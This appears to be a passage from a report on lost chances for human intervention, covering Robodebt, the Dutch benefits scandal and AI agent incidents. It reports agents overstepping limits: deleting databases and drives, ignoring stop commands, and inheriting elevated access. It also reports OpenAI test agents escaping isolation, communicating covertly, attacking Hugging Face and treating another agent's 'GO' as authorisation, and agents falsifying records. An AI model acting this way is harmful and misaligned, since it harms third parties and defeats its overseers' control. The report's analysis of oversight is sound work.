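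It also concluded that, with competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet committee met, the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead without new legislation. Later legal advice supports this. The outside law firm in 2018 and the government's central lawyers in 2019 both found against averaging, while an in-house lawyer at Social Services had defended its use as a last resort in 2017. But the 2018 draft shows that good advice can go unused, so the agency wants a formal opinion attached to any such proposal when it goes to ministers.

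### Leaving the correction to the affected person

After Human Services removed the officer's inquiry, the recipient was often the only person left who could catch a mistake before it became a debt. She knew her real income better than anyone at the department. In theory she had a good chance to correct the figure, because a letter asked her to go online and explain the difference.

In practice, many recipients could not use this chance. The letters went to addresses that might be several years out of date. The department deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number because it wanted people to respond online. People who disagreed might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. People who confirmed the yearly total were not warned that the software would then average it. The debt notices did not explain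 the calculation either, and UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* observes that people therefore could not assess whether a debt was wrong.

The pilots had already shown that most people would not make contact. According to the department's figures, 99,404 recipients had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

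Michigan's claimants were in a similar position. MiDAS gave them ten days to answer a questionnaire, which it often sent to an online account they no longer used. It could treat a failure to reply as a reason to find fraud. Both systems counted a missing answer as evidence against people who might never have seen the question.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system and overlooks the person subject to the decision. According to Ji, researchers ask whether a judge or caseworker exercised sound judgement, but they should also ask whether the affected person had room to understand, question and reshape the decision. The preprint is a philosophical argument, mostly about life choices such as careers, and does not test any system. Robodebt still illustrates the point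 well, because an investigator who looked only for a careless reviewer would often have found that nobody had reviewed the case.

In the housing case, the phone call had given the woman a chance to correct the record until managers abolished the call. But an investigator should be careful with this argument, because an office could easily use that chance as an excuse to stop checking the record itself. The six questions also apply to a recipient who does not reply to a letter: did she get it, could she understand it, and would an answer have changed anything?

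### Two faults in the Dutch system

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to prove afterwards how many hours of care they had used and what they had paid towards the cost. The tax administration wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. An algorithm, which people often blame for the scandal, helped choose whom to check, but a separate legal rule determined how much a mistake would cost.

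The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, describes both the selection model and the recovery rule in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). The selection model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and flagged suspect ones for closer scrutiny. Citizenship was one of its indicators, so it selected applicants of foreign origin. The recovery rule was the tax administration's "all or nothing" reading of the benefits law. A parent who could not document part of her costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if she had acted in good faith. The law had no workable hardship clause.

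Suppose a parent received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share. Without the model, she might have escaped a check, but a parent in the same position whom an official picked at random would still have had to repay €10,000. With a proportionate rule, the model would still have discriminated, but a mistake would have cost parents far less. An investigator therefore has to look both for the people who built or approved the model, who could have removed citizenship from it, and for those who interpreted the law, who could have limited the repayment.

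Some of the worst damage was done by a human team, which assumed in one investigation of a childminding centre that 80% of recipients were "bad" and 20% "good". The tax administration unlawfully stopped benefits for whole groups of parents, but eventually no fraud was found. Between 2012 and 2019 the administration labelled roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and 94% of the labels were unjustified. This figure measures something different from Michigan's 93%. It includes labels for which officials had recorded no proper reason, so it does not show that 94% of the parents had done nothing wrong.

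Warnings failed here too. In 2017 the tax administration's chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems in the system. Staff left it out of factsheets the ministry prepared for the responsible state secretary in 2019, and parliament received the full text only in December 2020. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the National Ombudsman had criticised the harsh fraud policy since 2010.

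The Venice Commission worked from a translated parliamentary report and online meetings, and said it could not establish causal links itself. The Dutch House of Representatives' later inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), went further, drawing on documents, private interviews and 40 public hearings under oath. It concluded that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people. The committee was also criticising its own institution, since parliament had passed the laws.

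Repaying families was easier than reversing their other losses. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families. Of 722 families that had asked for help, 30 had gained more visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children were back home. These figures show how little an intervention at this late stage could undo, though not that benefit debts caused each removal.

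### Scores that only the supplier could check

Most of the secrecy around Robodebt came from the government, but in a school district in Houston, Texas, it came from a software supplier. The district rated teachers partly with scores from the software company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on their students' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district did not verify the scores. When the teachers' union sued, a federal court found in 2017 that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct.

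It had also warned teachers that it could not promptly correct a single wrong score, because rerunning the analysis might change everyone else's. So a head teacher who doubted a score could not examine the calculation and had no practical way to get the score corrected. The district had given up both options when it agreed to use the system on those terms.

The court ruled only that the teachers' claim could go to trial, and the parties settled first. Nobody established how many scores were wrong. The union could show that errors would be hard to find but could not point to many, which is a weak position for anyone asking an organisation to stop using a system.

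### Answering for decisions without authority over them

An organisation can keep a person in her role and still take away her authority. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the systems they used. They call it "accountability-authority asymmetry" when workers still answer for outcomes that the software now partly or fully decides.

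The clearest example was the bank employees, who had to explain to customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. One said of refused applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the software had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to record it or change the recommendation. A moral crumple zone can form if such a customer later complains, because the employee she remembers is the person who had the least control over the refusal.

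Staff in management settings formally had more freedom. A recruiting director could depart from the software's recommendation, but he would have to explain that choice to his team, while following the recommendation needed no explanation. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Staff in that position can override the software but have lost some of the standing they need to do so. The doctors in the study, by contrast, kept the final say and regarded checking the software as part of their job.

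This is a small study, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that their three groups cover every workplace. Each kind of arrangement came from a different sector, so some of the differences between them may reflect how banks and hospitals work rather than how the software was set up. The interviews show how workers experienced their position but don't measure how many wrong decisions got through as a result.

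Staff can lose skill as well as standing. Some workers said that software had replaced the conversations with managers and colleagues through which they used to learn the job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that doctors who could check the software well when it arrived will still be able to do so a year later.

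People may also lack the relevant skill from the start. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, one of the factors that contributed to Withnell's misconduct was the "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch behind Robodebt. The department's lawyers could have supplied the missing knowledge, but the branch did not properly involve them.

### Did the early choices matter most?

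The inquiries largely support the view that decisions made before cases were reviewed did more harm than anything a reviewer did. Robodebt had removed most reviewers, and one misleading budget proposal affected hundreds of thousands of people. The Dutch House of Representatives reached a similar conclusion about legislation, and found that some errors in the law had lasted almost two decades.

Yet some of the people who could have done most to limit the harm became involved late. The Netherlands' highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, heard cases long after parents had received their demands. For years it upheld the "all or nothing" approach and overturned the decisions of lower courts that had sided with parents. In October 2019 it changed its interpretation and began to require proportionate treatment. Australian tribunal members also became involved late. They recognised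 the fault in averaging while the scheme was still running, but each of their decisions helped only one person. An investigator should therefore note both when someone made a decision and how many cases it could affect.

The Dutch reversal is also good evidence that the judges could have ruled differently earlier. Parliament did not widen the hardship clause until 2020, and the recovery provision kept its old wording until 2021, so the court changed course under essentially the same law. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the law did not oblige the tax office to make such disproportionate demands, so it did not oblige the courts to approve them.

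Individuals at Australia's two departments also had choices. Withnell's superior put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the scheme quickly and within its predicted cost. That pressure helps to explain what Withnell did, but the anti-corruption agency still found that he had deliberately misled his colleagues. He could have told them the truth, and Wilson could have told the Ombudsman what she had learned about averaging.

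An inquiry's findings also depend on its brief. The Dutch committee had to examine government policy, and it found failures throughout the state. The anti-corruption agency had to decide whether six people were corrupt, and it found that two were. The Royal Commission had a wider brief and wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The agency agreed with many of the Commission's criticisms but stressed that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. So when the agency cleared someone of corruption, it did not settle whether that person could have intervened effectively. For example, the officials who left the 2018 legal advice in draft could have had it finalised or sought a second opinion, whether or not anyone acted dishonestly.

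## What changes when an AI agent acts in many steps?

The housing caseworker saw one recommendation and clicked once. An AI agent may take dozens of actions after its user's last instruction, and any of them can change a file, send a message or spend money. There may be no single output for a reviewer to reject. An investigator therefore has to find when a person last instructed the agent or approved an action, list what the agent did after that, and ask who could have seen or stopped those actions at the time.

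### Evidence from 695 reported incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses published incidents to study how people lose control during that interval. It starts from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Each record summarises a case and links to press coverage.

The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and checked each one against its linked reports. They dropped 135 because the subject wasn't an AI agent in actual use, 52 because the agent had caused no real failure or harm, and 68 because the failure did not arise between an agent and the people around it, which left 695.

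The researchers checked 280 of the records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the unchecked records are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the true total. But all 23 fit the categories the researchers had already drawn up.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several types. They also rated each incident as low or high autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in every contribution the system makes, as in a conversation with a chatbot. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the person only delegates the task, approves proposals or watches the results. The study includes 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy, so most involve systems that are hardly agents, if an agent is a system that acts with few or no approvals. Two researchers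 coded 139 incidents independently and agreed almost perfectly on the level of autonomy, but somewhat less closely on the types of failure.

Seven of the 12 types bear directly on a person's chance to intervene:

| Type of failure | What people could not do | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | Stop an action once they saw the problem, because there was too little time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
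| Intervention or handoff failure | Regain control, although they tried to stop the system or bring in a human | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Undo the result, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Failure goes undetected | Notice an error before it affected later steps or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Limited visibility | See what the system was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
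| Insufficient control | Easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Overextended authority | Keep a permission to its original purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |

These counts come from published reports, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. Journalists tend to cover severe outcomes and consumer products, and companies rarely publicise failures they caught themselves. So although 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" involved high autonomy, Wang and colleagues do not infer that highly autonomous agents fail this way more often.

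All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. For example, an Apple phone feature announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. Nobody could have stopped the message, because it reached readers as soon as the software produced it. A more autonomous agent usually takes a series of steps during which someone could in principle intervene, but the opportunity passes before anyone can use it.

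The study's central finding is that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation deploys an agent as well as on the model. The settings that matter most are how much the agent does between human inputs, whether a person gives input before the harmful step, and whether the effect can be reversed. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If the agent had only been able to report prices, it would have given him a list instead.

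The study does not test the general claim, though the egg example is persuasive. Wang and colleagues compared reports of different incidents. They did not run one model on the same task under two sets of permissions, but they recommend that others do. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so some of the difference between the two levels may be due to differences between older and newer products. The high-autonomy group also includes both users who approved a plan before the agent started and users who only saw a summary afterwards, and only the first had a chance to reject the plan.

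Someone chooses the permissions, approval steps and backups before a task begins, so an investigator has good reason to start with those choices. She will probably have to ask the deployer for the details because, according to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records an agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, or who was harmed.

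### Nine seconds, and no checkpoint

The cases below come from the study, which relied on incident records and press reports. The companies' own logs might change some details.

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database in roughly nine seconds. The agent, part of the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data, and nothing made that obvious. The agent also deleted every backup stored at the same level as the database.

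A person watching the screen would have had to notice the command, understand it and stop the agent within those nine seconds, so this was a nominal intervention point at best. The useful chances came earlier. Whoever issued the token could have asked for a narrower one, but only if they knew how much this one allowed. The company could also have kept a backup that the token could not reach. The backup would have let the company undo the damage no matter how fast the agent acted or what anyone knew about the token.

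The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". An investigator shouldn't give such a confession much weight, because the agent generated it after the event and it doesn't help establish who gave the token its permissions or why the agent could access the backups.

A financial services firm used an AI agent to reconcile its accounts, and someone used a request that looked like routine administration to get the agent to export 45,000 customer records. The firm required no approval between the request and the export, and the system logged the operation only after the data had left. Speed was not the main problem, because even if the export had taken an hour, nobody would have had an occasion to refuse it.

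A product can have many approval steps but none for the action that caused harm, so an investigator should get a list of the actions that trigger a checkpoint and see whether the harmful one is on it. Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent may skip a checkpoint, or that people may approve everything that reaches them. The caseworker with sixty files had this last problem, and an investigator can look for it here with the same evidence.

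### A stop command that failed

A director of AI alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw start deleting her email in bulk. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

She noticed the problem, understood it, had every right to stop the agent and acted while most of the harm was still avoidable, but the commands she sent from her phone had no effect. Of the six questions about whether she had a real chance to intervene, the answer is no only for the last, and only for the phone. She could stop the agent from her computer, but reaching it took time.

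Something similar happened at an Australian telecommunications firm, where an incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The costs added up in the meantime, because stopping the bot would not recall technicians already on the road.

Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they used to give instructions. They used a second device, asked an administrator or, when a smart speaker was playing music at full volume at 2 a.m., relied on the police to enter the flat and unplug it. The researchers attribute part of this to people setting limits by typing rules into a prompt, which the agent weighs against other requests, rather than through permissions that the system enforces. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database after he had told it not to change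 anything.

If an office claims that its staff could always stop an agent, an investigator should ask whether anyone had ever tried to stop it mid-task from the device staff normally use.

### An agent with an engineer's authority

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. AWS normally required two people to approve a change to its live systems, but the engineer had elevated access, and the agent inherited it. Kiro deleted the environment it was working on in order to recreate it, which took an AWS service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours.

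This kind of loss is easy to overlook because the safeguard still exists on paper. AWS had a rule, but the account that made the change had enough access to bypass it. AWS had presumably given the engineer that access because it trusted the engineer's judgement, but the agent received the access without that judgement. An auditor who checks only whether the account was entitled to make the change could conclude that nothing went wrong. The investigator has to ask which person made the decision that the access was meant to allow, and here it seems that nobody did.

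It was at least the second such disruption within months, and AWS tightened its review requirements only after this one. AWS therefore probably had a better chance to intervene after the earlier disruption than on the day of this one.

### Harm to people who never used the agent

Undoing an agent's work is often harder than correcting a wrong answer. While clearing temporary files for one project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can add an "undo" button afterwards, because reversing an action depends on what it left intact.

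The person who needs the remedy may also be a stranger. One agent removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to put things right, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user, and no interface through which to object.

Hugging Face was in the same position in July 2026, on a far larger scale.

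### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to find out the most that the models could do. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

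OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without direct access to the internet. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they began using it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Researchers later counted about 1,200 agents on the message board during the July tests, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack.

The company gave three accounts of this. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July, before its investigation was complete. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and a summary for general readers, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on the same day. The technical report is the most detailed, and the dates below follow it:

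| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some disallowed internet access | OpenAI's accounts mention no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
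| 4–6 July | The package service failed under the agents' activity | Responders found an administrator-level compromise; their leaders were unaware of the board | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | The same | OpenAI let the tests restart |
| 8–10 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
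| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | That someone had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | That its agents were responsible, and from 20 July that they had probably attacked Hugging Face | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |

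The sources give different dates for the rebuilt package service. OpenAI's summary lists it under 8 July, but the technical report has it online at 01.16 UTC on 6 July, and the outside investigators also give 6 July. The earlier date must be right, since the tests resumed on 7 July. Almost two days therefore passed between the rebuild and the agents' return to the internet, although on the summary's timeline they seem to happen on the same day.

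### Who knew what?

The internal team made its observation in late May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has not identified the team in these accounts or explained whom the team told. The agents were being trained as well as tested at that point. OpenAI later found that the research model had sometimes been rewarded in training for tampering with its surroundings, and that it probed systems outside its task more often as one training run went on. Following up the observation in May might therefore have changed how the model went on to behave, whereas by July people could only restrict where it ran.

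The responders on 27 June knew more than anyone else who had a chance to act before the attack. They had a genuine alert, had traced it to the right test, and had found that agents were using the package service to communicate with each other and to reach further into the network. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service the day before. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

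OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the run continue. The alert may have looked less alarming because it came from ExploitGym, which exists to make agents attack software. An agent scanning a network could look like a test that was working. It is also unclear how much authority the on-call staff had. They "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which suggests that someone else may have made the decision, but OpenAI does not name that person or describe what they were told.

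The leaders of the response in early July had the authority to keep the tests paused, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests an urgent reason to restart them. But the existence of the message board, and what it meant that agents were communicating, "were not apparent" to these leaders, even though another team had found a message board in May and the responders in June had found one too. The people in the company who knew about the boards were not the ones with the authority to keep the tests paused. In its summary, OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

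The leaders' lack of information also affected how they understood their own repair. Rebuilding the package service wiped the message board as a side effect. Someone who thinks the problem is a stolen administrator account has little reason to check whether the agents have started communicating again. The agents reached the internet again at 00.06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

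During the attack, only people at Hugging Face clearly intervened, by detecting the intrusion and cutting off the agents' access. A large share of the agents had already stopped at about 01.30 on 12 July, including the ones that had done most to coordinate the attack. The outside investigators think that some external process ended them, but they don't know which one or why. This may have limited the attack more than anything else did, but no one has established that a person decided to stop the agents.

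On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed its incident publicly, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. On 19 July, at 12.03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17.37, more than five hours later. They did not connect the two investigations until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and compared findings with Hugging Face.

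OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but the attack had ended six days earlier, and the statement did not mention May, June or the outage in early July. An investigator working only from that statement would have started the timeline too late and included no human decisions from before the attack.

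### Which decision would have prevented the attack?

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough. OpenAI went further in early July by taking the whole service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the route to administrator access that it knew about, but the agents found other ways within two days. A stop in June would have helped mainly if it had led someone to ask eight days earlier what the agents were doing on the message board, when there was more time to find out.

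Keeping the tests paused on 7 July would have prevented this particular attack, because it grew out of runs that OpenAI started on or after that day. Of the human decisions that OpenAI has described, this one is the closest to an effective intervention point. The leaders had the authority to delay the restart and were apparently under no deadline. They did not have the full picture, but they knew that their test environment had just suffered an administrator-level compromise, which was a good reason to wait even without knowing about the message board. But a pause would only have postponed the trouble unless OpenAI had used it to find out what its other staff already knew.

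People could also have intervened when OpenAI set up the tests. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its exercises might be impossible to solve. OpenAI checked this after the attack and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 22% of the test and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that looked for other routes were the ones that were stuck. Someone could have removed the unsolved exercises or rewarded agents for reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. However, removing the unsolved exercises would make it harder to measure the most that a model can do, because that requires exercises that earlier models failed.

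OpenAI itself stresses monitoring as a chance to intervene. On many of its training runs, it used software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and flags signs of misconduct. It did not use this software on these tests. There is a clear argument for switching off safeguards that block hacking when the aim is to measure hacking. That argument doesn't apply to monitoring, because reading an agent's reasoning would not have stopped it from doing anything.

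According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but when OpenAI reviewed the incident, it tuned its monitors to the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in it. If the current system benefits from that tuning, it will perform better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The alert on 27 June reached people who correctly identified its source, but the run continued.

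OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. For the most severe ones, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test went on unless someone decided to stop it. It is harder to say whether the new rule would have stopped the June run. Nobody seems to have thought that alert was false. They judged that it was not serious enough, so the outcome would have depended on whether OpenAI counted it among the most severe. In August, the company was still working out how to rate the severity of such behaviour.

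OpenAI also ran an experiment close to the test of deployment settings that Wang and colleagues asked for. It gave models ExploitGym tasks again, this time with the instructions and supporting software from its products. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that settings matter a great deal, but the experiment measured what the agents did, not what a person could have seen or stopped. OpenAI was also testing its own models, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment.

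In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary of the same date, it writes "should have", which is a slightly stronger admission that people missed a real chance. An investigator needs to keep these claims apart, because the records can largely show whether someone was able to intervene, but judging whether they should have also requires a standard for what a careful company would have done with the same information. The summary leaves out the alert of 27 June, which is the best evidence for the stronger claim.

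### When the approval comes from another agent

During the attack, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

No person was involved in that sequence, and the second agent had no more authority than the first. In a log, however, it could easily pass for a working checkpoint, with a pause, an approval and then the action. An investigator should therefore trace every approval back to an identifiable person. If the chain ends with another agent, as it did here, the checkpoint was not an intervention point.

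The confusion can also affect the investigation. The outside researchers used AI agents to help read the transcripts, and one of these agents played down a deceptive act by an agent in the attack. A second research agent, asked to look at the same act, suggested that the concern might be overstated because the agent in the attack had obtained approval from the message board.

### What the outside investigators could examine

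OpenAI invited two organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

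The three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and only one transcript came from before the rebuild.

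Within those limits, they had unusually good access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They could question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke to nine of them in some depth. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

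This let METR correct part of OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored. Many could already produce the answer the test asked for, but they assumed in their reasoning that a scoring system would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

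The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, expect they missed others, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, agents had falsified parts of entries, though only on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell. They also couldn't question the main research model, because OpenAI had made it inaccessible after the attack.

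OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR states that, apart from any removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

The more important limit for a study of human intervention is that the investigators had agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation process, or its plans to put things right. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about what the agents did after 7 July, but almost none about why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue or restarted the tests.

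OpenAI's own account is the only source for those decisions. To test it, an investigator would need the on-call staff's messages from 27 June and records showing who received their advice, who approved the restart, and what that person had read beforehand. She would also want to know what the team that noticed the message board in May did next. When OpenAI published its report in August, it said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

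## How reliable are reconstructions made after the event?

The on-call staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June did not know that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. An investigator who knows about the attack has to judge what the staff could have seen without that knowledge, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

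Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more probable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints them. Students in Israel read a roughly 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the real one, so three of these groups read a false ending.

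These are the average estimates for the war, with 20 people in each group:

| Outcome | People who did not know the ending | People who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

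The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students used a seven-point scale to rate the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those given no ending. A missed warning can come to seem more important in the same way. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

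Asking people to set the ending aside hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 students to guess how people who didn't know the ending had answered, which is close to an investigator's job. The students who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

It can be reasonable to raise a probability estimate somewhat after learning the outcome, because the outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff accepts this, and he notes that nobody can establish the correct probability for a single historical event. But this doesn't excuse the students who failed to reconstruct what someone who didn't know the outcome would have thought.

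Later results are mixed. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants. The groups differed by an average of 0.6 standard deviations (*d* = 0.60), usually considered a medium-sized effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this success and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The failures have very similar titles and conclusions, so both may describe the same Brazilian sample of 431 people. The study of that sample found no significant difference in its main test and only a small effect (*d* = 0.12) when it combined all the comparisons. An investigator should therefore expect some bias but can't correct for it by subtracting ten points.

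Outcome bias, a related mistake, is judging the quality of a decision by its result. The housing caseworker may have approved all sixty files that day after the same brief look. If so, her review was equally poor in every case, but if 59 of the recommendations were right, only the remaining one would lead to an inquiry. The bias can also protect people, because a careless decision that happens to end well may never attract attention.

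Both biases affect how the alert of 27 June looks now. Suppose the on-call staff had handled 100 similar alerts that month, and 99 had led to nothing. An investigator who reads only the one that mattered will find it more striking than the staff did. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real number. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to the company citing a Time report in which an employee said that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". This could mean that the alert was hard to tell from the others, or that OpenAI had many more warnings than it has described. The investigator would need to see the other alerts to find out. She would also need to know how disruptive it was to stop a test. If a pause caused little disruption, it might have been right to pause for all 100.

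### Dekker's objection to "could have"

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker distinguishes an old view of human error, which treats it as the conclusion of an investigation, from a new view, which treats it as a symptom of deeper problems. Investigators who take the new view start from the error and ask about people's tools, tasks and organisation.

He objects to phrases such as "she could have rejected it" and "she should have checked" because they describe events that did not happen. Listing what the caseworker failed to do does not explain why she acted as she did. The investigator can also pick out the missing action only by knowing which one would have helped, and the phrase is then a judgement presented as an explanation.

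Dekker's objection to counterfactuals is a serious one for any search for lost chances to intervene. It is right about explanation, but it can't rule out counterfactuals altogether, because Dekker's preferred explanations also depend on them. An investigator who blames the screen layout is claiming that another layout would have made a difference. Anyone who recommends a change or asks an organisation to answer for a harm has to make a similar claim.

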